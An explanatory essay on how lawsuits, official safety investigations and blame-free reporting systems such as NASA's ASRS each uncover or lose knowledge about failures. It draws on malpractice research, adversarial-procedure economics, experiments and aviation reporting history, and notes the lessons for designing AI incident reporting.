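# Blame and learning from failure: what lawsuits, safety investigations and blame-free reporting reveal, and what this means for AI incidents

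## Two ways of finding out why something failed

After a serious failure, such as a death in surgery or a near-collision between aircraft, people can look for the cause in two ways. The first is a fault-finding process, which aims to decide who is legally or morally responsible. Examples are lawsuits, prosecutions and enforcement actions by regulators. The second is to look for causes without assigning responsibility. Governments do this through safety investigations, which are official inquiries that do not decide liability. Hospitals and aviation authorities also do it through blame-free reporting, in which people report errors under a promise of confidentiality, protection from punishment, or both. Designers of incident reporting for artificial intelligence (AI) now have to choose between these methods or combine them, and the choice depends on whether each one produces knowledge that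 the other misses.

*A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013), a study of how American hospitals use lawsuits, quotes an insurance executive's hypothetical example of a mistake that incident reporting misses and a lawsuit reveals. A doctor reads a patient's X-ray as normal. Three years later the patient comes back short of breath, with lung cancer, and somebody pulls up the old film. The hospital's incident reporting system has no entry for the mistake, because staff report the errors they notice and nobody noticed this one. Anyone relying on that system would conclude that the visit had gone well. When the patient sues, the hospital hears that its doctor misread the film.

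### From complaint to settlement

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. The details below come from the US federal court rules, which *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. State courts hear most malpractice suits and have their own rules, but the sequence is much the same.

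The injured person, the plaintiff, begins by filing a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*, this document describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy, usually money. If the case survives the defendant's first objections, the two sides meet to plan discovery. Each side must disclose, without being asked, only the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case, so it can withhold an embarrassing email until the other side asks for it.

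In discovery, either side may ask for any relevant document, database, recording or physical object, as long as the burden is proportionate to the stakes. It may also ask to enter a building and test the equipment. The other side has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything as a result. It can refuse to hand over privileged material, meaning documents or conversations that it has a legal right to keep out of discovery. Every US state gives some form of privilege to hospital peer reviews, in which doctors assess a colleague's care.

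Next, lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions, before any trial. Each side can take up to ten depositions without special permission, and each deposition can last up to seven hours. A lawyer may object to a question, but the witness generally still has to answer unless the answer would breach a privilege or a court order. When the witness is a company, it must choose someone to testify about what the company knows or could reasonably find out on the listed topics. One hospital risk manager told Schwartz that a deposition can expose a gap when a lawyer produces an established hospital policy that the witness has never seen.

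Both sides also hire experts. An expert who will testify usually has to write a report that gives every opinion, the facts behind it and the fee, and the other side can then question the expert about it. In the missed-cancer case, a second radiologist would study the old film and say whether a competent reader should have seen the tumour. The other side can ordinarily learn nothing from experts whom a party consults but does not plan to call as witnesses. A company can therefore hire an engineer to find out why its product failed and keep the answer to itself, although the other side can still request the underlying records.

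Judges can enforce discovery orders by holding a party that disobeys in contempt of court, treating the disputed facts as proved, or ruling for the other side. If a party lets electronic records be lost to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were damaging to that party's case.

U.S. Courts notes in a guide for journalists that the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. It also warns reporters that they have no right to attend depositions, that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, and that settlement terms often stay private. A judge may also issue a protective order limiting who may see material from discovery, for instance to guard a trade secret. A finished malpractice case does leave a closed claim, a file with medical records, testimony and expert reviews. Insurers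 and medical researchers can study these files years later, but the public mostly cannot.

### From report to warning

The best-known blame-free system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and hazards, and they sent in 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to the reports after they arrive.

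Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They group reports of the same event and choose which ones deserve closer study, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. It removes identifying details from the rest, adds the coded account to a public database and destroys the original, after which it can no longer contact the reporter with questions.

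If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning, with names removed, to whoever can fix it. One warning in 2023 concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another concerned two charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and the FAA said it would correct the discrepancy. NASA cannot order such repairs itself, since *Program Outputs* states that the system has no operational authority and acts through others.

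By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued only 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. The FAA cautions that nobody investigates reports that don't lead to an alert, so those reports are unverified.

The FAA may still find that a pilot who files a report broke a rule, but it waives any fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show incompetence. This is a form of just culture, the policy of punishing recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. Because the waiver excludes accidents, it mostly rewards people for reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

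### Silence and concealment

One argument against blame is that it discourages insiders from sharing what only they know about an error. *To Err Is Human*, the 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, made medical error a public issue. It argued that most errors come from faulty systems, which hospitals can repair only if staff describe what went wrong. It said that letting plaintiffs' lawyers obtain these descriptions "encourages silence about errors committed or observed", a claim that Hyman and Silver (2005) quote and dispute in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* On this view, doctors don't report their mistakes because the reports could be used against them in court. Other doctors then repeat the mistakes, and lawyers can't obtain the reports through discovery because nobody wrote them.

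Some direct testimony supports this. South Carolina protects doctors' peer reviews from discovery in lawsuits, but not nurses'. The risk manager of a small hospital there told Schwartz that the hospital therefore holds no nurse reviews, although they could be very useful for patient safety.

The opposing view is that organisations hide what nobody can force them to show. Hyman and Silver reply to the first argument that if doctors keep quiet about errors to protect themselves, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the profession to police itself without the threat of lawsuits. They also list other reasons for silence and poor care, including a professional culture that humiliates people who make mistakes and a payment system under which hospitals often lose money when they improve care. Abolishing liability would leave these problems in place and remove one source of outside pressure.

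Some comparisons support them. The research that Schwartz reviews found that doctors also underreport in specialties where patients seldom sue. It found that doctors in New Zealand, which compensates patients without a negligence suit, underreport almost as much as doctors in the United States. Countries and specialties differ in other ways, so this does not show that fear of lawsuits has no effect, but it makes it hard to believe that fear explains most of the underreporting. Most of the hospital staff who answered Schwartz's survey said that legal discovery turns up new and useful safety information, though only about 8% of recipients replied.

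The two camps could both be right, because they are partly talking about different information. Blame-free reporting reveals things that people could have kept quiet about without anyone noticing. Legal discovery draws on existing records and on witnesses whom a lawyer can identify.

The same dispute now arises over AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concludes that systems which serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. In its example, companies report voluntarily to a regulator, and the system fails if they expect to be fined. But the fines cause that problem, so a regulator that could demand the same information and had no power to punish would not face it in the same form.

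### Four features that travel together

"Blame" in this debate covers at least four things that are worth separating. The first is the power to compel evidence. The second is a party with a motive to investigate, someone who gains if the cause comes out and will keep asking after everyone else has lost interest. The third is punishment, which is what potential reporters fear. The fourth is publication, which determines whether anyone outside the inquiry learns the result.

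The table shows how six processes usually combine them, though the details vary by country and statute. One of these, a postmortem, is an organisation's written account of how one of its systems failed, and usually doesn't name culprits. Another, no-fault compensation, pays injured people without proof that anyone was negligent, usually in place of a right to sue.

| Process | Power to compel evidence | Party with a motive to dig | Punishment | Publication |
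|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Yes, through discovery | Yes, the plaintiff | Damages, though an insurer often pays | Most court filings are open; discovery material and settlements often are not |
| Prosecution | Yes, though suspects can refuse to testify | Yes, the prosecutor | Fines or prison | Trials are open; much of the investigators' file is not |
| Safety investigation | Often, by statute | Partly: finding causes is the investigators' job, but they win nothing by it | None from the investigators | Usually a public report |
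| Confidential reporting | No | Weak: analysts may call back but rarely investigate | Often waived for honest mistakes | Warnings and anonymous accounts |
| Company postmortem | Only an employer's authority over its own staff and systems | Weak: the company decides how far to look | Usually none | The company decides |
| No-fault compensation | Limited, mostly to records behind the claim | Weak: the claimant need not prove negligence | None from the scheme | Mostly statistics |

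The row for safety investigations matters most for the argument because it shows that investigators can compel evidence without assigning blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena witnesses and records, but it does not decide who is liable, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Lawsuits differ from voluntary reports in several ways, so if they turn up more, the power to compel evidence may be the whole reason. A fairer test would compare lawsuits with safety investigations of the same failures.

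Compulsion is only part of the explanation, though. An insurance executive told Schwartz about a woman who died of a haemorrhage in childbirth. The hospital's peer reviewers called the outcome unfortunate and found no malpractice. After the family sued, the insurer consulted three or four experts, looking for one to defend the obstetrician, and all of them criticised the care. The hospital already had the evidence, but the lawsuit created a reason to show it to outsiders.

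The missed cancer is different again, because the hospital mainly lacked information about what had later happened to its patient. A lawsuit provides that information, but a phone call could too. Another of Schwartz's interviewees said that hospitals in his area had begun to call each other when they found signs of an earlier error, such as an object that another hospital's surgeons had left inside a patient.

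### What would count as lost knowledge

In this comparison, a process loses knowledge when a different process would have produced that knowledge from the same events. If a doctor hides an error for fear of colleagues' contempt, and would hide it even without the threat of a lawsuit, liability has not caused the loss.

Some failures never enter any record. Lawsuits leave out nearly all near misses, because nobody has an injury to sue over, and they also leave out most injuries. In the studies Schwartz collects, between 2% and 10% of negligently injured patients sue. Incident reports, by contrast, miss the errors that are discovered only after the patient has gone home.

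In other cases the record exists, but nobody traces the cause. A pilot's report to NASA may accurately describe a moment of confusion without explaining what caused it. Lawyers can also stop too early because they need a defendant, so malpractice suits tend to focus on what individual doctors did and overlook failures in the wider system. About a third of malpractice claims come from people who were not injured by negligence, so the number of lawsuits overstates how much hospitals could learn from them.

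People can also find the cause of a failure and never share it. A peer review committee may correctly identify the cause but keep it confidential under legal privilege, and the parties to a lawsuit may do so but then sign a confidential settlement. Either way, a doctor at another hospital who is about to make the same mistake gets no warning.

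## What theory and laboratory experiments predict

Economists and psychologists have mostly studied this question by comparing two kinds of court procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the two opposing parties collect the evidence, while in an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another neutral official collects it. American courts mostly use the adversarial procedure, and many courts in continental Europe lean towards the inquisitorial one. The comparison tests whether people who gain from a particular answer find out more than people who don't. It doesn't test blame-free reporting directly, because both procedures end in a ruling for one side or the other.

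### When rival parties reveal the truth

In the standard model, which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1986, a judge depends on parties who know the facts and care about the decision. They can withhold facts but can't lie, because the judge can check whatever they present.

Under these rules, even a single self-interested party may reveal everything. Suppose a manufacturer knows how often its brakes failed in testing, and the judge knows that it knows. If the manufacturer stays silent, the judge assumes the worst. A manufacturer with a middling failure rate would therefore rather publish it than be taken for the worst in the industry. Once the middling manufacturers have published, the judge thinks even less of those that stay silent. In the end, only the manufacturer with the worst record has nothing to gain by publishing, so the judge can infer its record from its silence.

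The argument assumes a judge who knows which facts exist, knows what the party wants and draws the harshest inference from silence. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informed parties can make up for a less sophisticated judge. If, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants the judge to act on it, that party will reveal it, and even a judge who naively believes the evidence presented will decide correctly.

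But the opposing party has to be informed too. An injured patient was often unconscious when the injury happened, and a customer can't see a company's logs. If one side holds all the data, competition between the parties doesn't help, and the judge must again infer what silence means, which is easy only when the judge is sure the records exist.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 companies have had accidents, half of them are at fault, and 90 kept logs that would settle the question. The 45 companies that can clear themselves with their logs hand them over. Of the 55 that stay silent, 50 are at fault, so a judge who treats silence as an admission is right 91% of the time. If only 20 companies had kept logs, 10 would clear themselves and 90 would stay silent. Fifty of those 90 would be at fault, so the judge would be right only 56% of the time.

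A company that deletes its logs, or never makes any, can therefore pass for one that has none for innocent reasons. A court rule prevents this by letting a jury presume that deliberately lost records were unfavorable to the company, but only if somebody can show that the records once existed.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding or falsifying information is burdensome, one party's openness can encourage the other's. When disclosure is burdensome, each party may rely on the other to disclose, and adding an informed party can leave the judge worse off. By that logic, adding lawsuits to a reporting system could make a hospital less forthcoming, even if it doesn't fear punishment, if it expects the patient's lawyer to uncover the information.

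### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the facts. In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) asked who would make the effort to find them.

In the simplest version of their model, there may be evidence for changing something and evidence against, and an investigator has to search for each separately. Nobody can observe how hard the investigator looks, so the employer can only tie pay to the decision that follows. Evidence on only one side moves the decision to that side, but evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves things as they were, as if the investigator had found nothing.

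Suppose an employer pays a neutral investigator whenever the evidence moves the decision away from the status quo, in either direction, and each search for evidence on one side succeeds 40% of the time. After one search, the investigator has a 40% chance of being paid. Searching on the other side too raises this only to 48%, because the new evidence may cancel out the evidence from the first search. The second search takes as much work as the first but adds only a fifth as much to the chance of payment. If searches succeed half the time, the second adds nothing, and above that it lowers the chance. Paying the investigator when the status quo stands doesn't help either, because the investigator could then collect the money without searching.

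Using two advocates avoids this problem. Each earns a reward only if the decision goes her way, so searching raises her chance of earning it from zero to 24%, the chance that she finds something and her opponent doesn't. A large enough reward makes both search.

The result depends heavily on how the neutral investigator is paid. An air-crash investigator builds a reputation on reports that other engineers can inspect, and may care about getting the cause right. If employers can reward thorough work directly, or hire people who value it, the case for advocates weakens. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence against their own side, so a model that assumes they must report it leaves out much of the downside of using them.

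Later models differ mainly in which of these problems they include. In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, the adversarial procedure works better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on whichever side is more likely to have evidence. In Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), each party shows the court only its most favourable evidence, while a neutral inquirer averages a sample. Neither procedure is always better, because the parties know more but the inquirer is unbiased. Demougin and Deffains (2008) note in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate, whereas a state can decide how much to spend on a neutral inquiry. Fluet and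 Lanzi show in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that using cross-examination to counter selective evidence can make rulings worse if there are no safeguards.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that lawsuits mostly waste money. *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* (Zywicki, 2007) reproduces his illustration. If each party pays for 45% of the effort in an American case and the government pays for 10%, then 55% of the effort goes towards the right answer and 45% towards the wrong one. If a European court does 90% of the work and each party does 5%, the split is 95 to 5. Tullock made up these percentages, and he admitted that he had no data behind his belief that European courts are more accurate.

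Zywicki replies that somebody has to discover the truth before anyone can obscure it, and that a judge who alone controls the search may investigate too little without anyone noticing. He also concedes that much of what lawyers dig up never changes the verdict, and that the money spent finding it is then wasted. Judging evidence by whether it changes the verdict is sensible for a court but poorly suited to preventing accidents. Which software version failed may be irrelevant to whether the company has to pay, and still be the most useful fact in the file.

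### What partisans and neutrals did in experiments

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students investigate a fictional case in which a man stabbed his friend in a tavern fight. The issue was whether the man had acted in self-defence. The students used points to buy facts, with each fact requiring more points than the last, and then chose which facts to pass to the judge. Half of the students each represented one of the two men and believed that their pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied the share of facts that favoured a student's side, setting it at 25%, 50% or 75%.

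When only 25% of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutrals. There was no reliable difference in the other conditions. The partisans also told the judge almost nothing that hurt their side, so pairs of opposing partisans gave the judge no more distinct facts than pairs of neutrals did, even though some partisans had searched harder.

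Partisans changed the balance of the facts the judge heard. When 25% of the facts favored one man and 75% went against him, two partisans presented a split of about 36 to 64, while two neutrals presented the facts roughly as they were. Lind and colleagues see this as an advantage, because early evidence can be unrepresentative and the losing side's extra effort corrects for that. If the early evidence was representative, the same effort distorts the judge's view of the facts.

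Pairs of one partisan and one neutral did worst in one respect, because they shifted the evidence towards the partisan's side every time. An even split became 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and a 75 to 25 advantage became 88 to 12. Of the arrangements, this one most resembles a company's lawyers dealing with a neutral regulator while nobody represents the injured. The result suggests that a neutral inquiry needs either its own access to the records or somebody on the other side.

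Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) tested whether adversarial and inquisitorial procedures could reveal a fact that one party wanted to hide. Two parties competed for a sum of money, and a referee decided how to divide it. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled all the questioning and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions and the parties were only witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that discredited his claim.

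Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr. Wrong's opponent, "Mr. Right", knew. When only Mr. Wrong had any inkling of the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both counts when Mr. Right had a clue about the fact. According to Zywicki's survey, adversarial lawyers are especially good at uncovering private information, but this experiment supports that only when they already have some idea where to look.

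That condition fits the two medical cases from Schwartz's interviews. The family of the woman who died in childbirth knew that something had gone badly wrong and when, while the patient with the missed tumour had no sign of the error until the old film turned up. Somebody harmed by a faulty credit-scoring program may never find out, in which case a regulator who can inspect the program is more likely to discover the fault.

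Both procedures sometimes fail to reveal the hidden fact. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when this happened, referees in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money equally. An equal split may be a reasonable way to end a dispute, but nobody learns what happened from it.

Competition can also help listeners who can't check the facts themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, found that competition between two experts helped subjects make better decisions, although some standard theory predicted it wouldn't.

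None of these experiments gives a number that transfers to a hospital or a software company. Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that people probably use different mental processes in different settings, so a result from an artificial task may not hold elsewhere. The students in the stabbing case bought facts from a prepared list, whereas real investigators have to work out which facts exist, and their opponents can refuse requests, delay or lose evidence. The finding that results depend on who has a clue deserves more confidence than any of the percentages, because Milgrom and Roberts's theory also depends on what the opposing party knows.

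### Accountability, loyalty and hindsight

The witnesses discussed so far knew the truth and chose whether to tell it. People can also deceive themselves about why something failed, and expecting to answer for the failure affects how they think.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. Accountability most reliably improves thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares more about the reasoning than the result, has a legitimate reason to ask and has not revealed its own views. People tend to shift their views towards what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and once they have committed themselves they put their effort into defending what they did.

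A surgeon who knows during an operation that someone may later review the record may take more care. By the time a lawyer questions the same surgeon three years after a death, the surgeon has long since settled on a version of events. Liability could therefore improve decisions while making later explanations of them less reliable.

Blame-free reporting has a milder form of the problem. A pilot who reports to NASA also writes after the event, and because the FAA's waiver covers only unintended violations, the pilot has a reason to remember the violation as unintended. Employers create similar pressures even when no lawyer is involved. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability sometimes led people to stress information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. An engineer who explains a crashed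 service to the managers who approved its launch faces much the same pressure.

Being assigned a side in a dispute can also bias how people judge the evidence. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe experiments by Dan Simon and colleagues in which participants were each assigned a role and then read the same evidence. The researchers told them that the judge had already decided the case, then asked for their own verdicts. The verdicts leaned towards the assigned side, even though they could no longer help that side. Simon's group also had people investigate a university cheating case for either the university or the student. Spamann (2024) considers this design closer to a lawyer's job than experiments on political bias are. Lawyers and hired experts may therefore sincerely believe a slanted account. For the same reason, testimony deserves more weight when it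 goes against the witness's own side, as the testimony of the insurer's experts did in the childbirth case.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the story ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

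The severity of an injury also distorts judgments of the care that preceded it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review real cases of patient injury, the same job an expert witness does. Each case came in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

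In the missed-cancer case, a radiologist who reviews the film for the plaintiff knows there is a tumour to find. A fairer test would mix the film with others and not tell the radiologist what happened to the patients. Safety investigators also know that the aircraft crashed, so they judge with hindsight even when they assign no blame, though a wrong judgment may then do less harm. After a near miss, hindsight can bias the judgment in the opposite direction, because a harmless outcome makes a reckless decision look sound.

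### An invented example

The models can't show how many failures each system would reveal, because that depends on how often people report and sue. The figures below are invented, but they show which facts one would need to know.

Suppose 100 failures occur. Staff notice 60 at once, and the other 40 surface only later. If staff have immunity and nobody can sue, they report 80% of the failures they notice. If injured people can sue and reports have no protection, staff report 50% of the failures they notice, and lawsuits reveal a tenth of all unreported failures. In a combined system, the law protects reports but still lets injured people sue, so staff report 80% of the failures they notice and lawsuits reveal a tenth of all unreported failures.

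| System | Reported | Noticed at once, revealed only by a lawsuit | Surfaced later, revealed by a lawsuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, no lawsuits | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Liability, unprotected reports | 30 | 3 | 4 | 37 |
| Protected reports and lawsuits | 48 | 1.2 | 4 | 53.2 |

Immunity reveals more failures than liability in this example because fear reduces reporting so sharply. If liability lowered the reporting rate only from 80% to 71%, it would reveal slightly more than immunity. Schwartz's comparison with New Zealand makes a drop that small plausible. Liability would also reveal more if staff immediately noticed fewer than 29 of the 100 failures, or if more than about 26% of unreported failures reached court, though injured patients sue far less often than that.

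The combined system reveals more failures than immunity alone only if staff believe the promise of protection. If the possibility of lawsuits pushed their reporting rate below about 70%, immunity alone would reveal more. It would also reveal more if hospitals with immunity traced their former patients and found more than 13% of the late-surfacing failures that way.

On these figures, the combined system also does better than liability alone. It would do so even if its lawsuits revealed nothing, because its 48 reports exceed liability's total of 37. Liability alone would come out ahead on a simple count only if protected reporting fell below 50%, the rate at which staff report without protection.

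A simple count gives a two-paragraph report the same weight as a lawsuit with sworn testimony. If a lawsuit counts as three reports, liability alone scores 51 and overtakes immunity, which stays at 48. The combined system scores about 64. Liability alone would overtake the combined system only if a lawsuit counted as more than ten reports, and even that assumes that a reported failure never goes to court. If protected reports did not stop patients from suing over the same failures, the combined system would have at least as many lawsuits as liability alone, and more reports.

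## Aviation: what happened to reports when penalties were lifted

In the invented example, the ranking of the three systems depended on how much more people report when the law protects them. Aviation has some real figures on this. Since 1968, governments have several times changed what happens to pilots and air traffic controllers who report their own mistakes, and in some cases somebody counted the reports before and after. Aviation also has a separate system of safety investigations for crashes.

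### Keeping crash findings out of court

Most countries investigate crashes under Annex 13, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, and countries must keep it separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. They also can't release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other uses unless an authority decides that releasing them matters more than the damage to future investigations. Prosecutors can still open their own inquiry into the same crash, as French prosecutors routinely do.

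A US statute keeps National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports out of damages suits. The board's regulations apply this ban to the final report, which contains its analysis and finding of probable cause, but let litigants use the investigators' separate factual reports. A jury may therefore hear flight recorder data without the board's conclusions.

The statute protects the board more than the people who talk to it. A manufacturer's candour with investigators can still hurt it in court. If it admits that its engineers had worried about a valve, the families' lawyers can't read the board's conclusions to a jury, but they can demand the engineers' emails in discovery and question the engineers under oath.

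### Future defendants on the investigating team

That matters because the NTSB relies on the companies involved. It has only about 400 staff to cover every form of transport, so it invites organisations with relevant expertise to join an investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, these usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Their engineers help examine wreckage and run tests, and the parties can propose findings. But the NTSB's staff write the analysis, and its board members vote on the cause. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and victims' families can't be parties.

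RAND, a research institute, examined this arrangement for the NTSB in *Safety in the Skies* (2000). It found that the likely parties to a major investigation are also the likely defendants in the lawsuits that follow, and that this conflict of interest can make the process unreliable, especially in complex accidents with a lot of money at stake. RAND didn't estimate how often parties had withheld information. Reynard, a director of NASA's reporting system, made a similar complaint about individuals in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, writing that the possible consequences of admitting an error "frequently thwart timely and accurate fact-finding" even when the crew survives.

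RAND still recommended keeping the parties and adding outside experts from universities and government laboratories. The crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994 shows why. Boeing suspected that a pilot had pushed the wrong rudder pedal, while the pilots' union suspected a rudder malfunction, and each had an interest in its own explanation. The investigation took more than four years. According to *The Mystery of Flight 427*, by the journalist Bill Adair, a Boeing engineer studying data from a test of the rudder's control valve noticed that a jam could make the rudder move the wrong way. Without Boeing's involvement, the NTSB might have had the same data but nobody who could interpret it as well.

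The parties to that case also disagreed with one another, and Milgrom and Roberts expected competition to bring out the facts under that condition. The system looks weaker when the same wrong answer would suit every party, since none of them represents the passengers. The proposed NTSB for AI would likewise depend on developers' engineers. Investigators and prosecutors both examined the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which allows a closer comparison.

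### What a report to NASA protects

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators then learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

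The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA in April 1976. A federal regulation now forbids the FAA to use a pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, such as from another pilot, it still waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported it, on the conditions described earlier. The FAA records the violation, which bars the pilot from another waiver for five years. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but called the ban on using reports "essential".

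If a pilot writes to NASA about an accident or a crime, neither protection applies. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the pilot's name attached. ASRS therefore collects almost nothing about the events that lead to lawsuits, and its success is weak evidence of whether people would speak frankly after someone had died. The ban also applies only to the FAA, so an airline that learns of a mistake can still discipline its pilot.

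### When the rules changed

The FAA offered immunity before ASRS existed. It had asked pilots to report near mid-air collisions since 1959, but it believed that many kept quiet for fear of punishment, and it couldn't tell how often such events happened or why. In *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and controllers, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if an investigation revealed a violation.

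The episode people cite for the effect of withdrawing immunity is weak evidence. According to industry testimony reported in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA revoked the immunity for near midair collision reports after about a year, the number of reports "fell dramatically", and the agency gave up on the programme. That timing is probably wrong, because the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971. The testimony gives no counts, and it came from people who were trying to save a similar immunity in 1979. The fall can't be checked against the federal table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, which starts in 1980. Some of the fall may also have been due to fewer near collisions, because the FAA was changing its procedures in those years to keep aircraft apart.

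The reporting programme's move from the FAA to NASA in 1976 is more informative. According to Eisenbraun, the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of the early results, gives 1,464 reports in the first quarter. To Eisenbraun, the jump seems to confirm that immunity was critical. But the FAA had already offered to waive penalties, so immunity alone can't explain the difference. The main change was that pilots no longer had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Aviation organisations, most of which had opposed the FAA's version, also agreed to recommend NASA's to their members, which may account for part of the rise.

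Three years later the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. At the time, a single prompt report protected everyone involved in an incident, whoever had filed it. Bond said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He added that at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Critics answered that the FAA had caused much of the trouble itself, because in about 28% of the blocked cases it had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

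Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver of penalties protected only the person who filed a report, and only if that person had no violation on record since the programme began in 1975 (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 1979). The FAA later shortened that period to five years.

The totals show no sign of the predicted collapse in reporting. NASA had received over 17,000 reports by June 1979, or about 450 a month. *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, by Cheaney and Billings, gives a total of more than 25,000 about four years after the system opened. By these figures, reports arrived at least as fast after the change as before. Both totals are rounded, so only a large drop would be visible.

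Eisenbraun pointed out that a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report and would have to file one too, so NASA might receive the same number of reports about fewer incidents. Pilots who already had a violation on record had lost their reason to file, and their reports might have been the most useful.

Denmark made a much larger change in 2001, when a new law made incident reports confidential. The law also protected air traffic controllers from prosecution and discipline if they reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or mistakes due to drink or drugs. Controllers had feared both punishment and publicity, since journalists could obtain their reports under freedom of information law. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation working group, says that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

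No other episode shows such a large increase in reports, but the law changed several things at once. Besides granting immunity, it made reporting compulsory, penalised controllers who failed to report, and made breaching confidentiality an offence. Controllers who filed in 2002 might have been responding to the immunity, the secrecy or the new duty. Some of the 900 reports were probably about minor events that nobody would have written up before. The law does show that a government can both compel reports and protect the people who make them, which the usual contrast between voluntary and mandatory systems tends to obscure.

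Several US airlines ran reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and their unions. Some lapsed around 2008, including the pilots' programme at American Airlines, after unions and managers failed to agree on how far a report should protect a pilot from company discipline. The airlines keep such reports private, so outsiders can't easily compare the number of reports before and after the lapses. The dispute shows that a regulator's promise of leniency may not be enough to get people to report mistakes if they could still lose their jobs.

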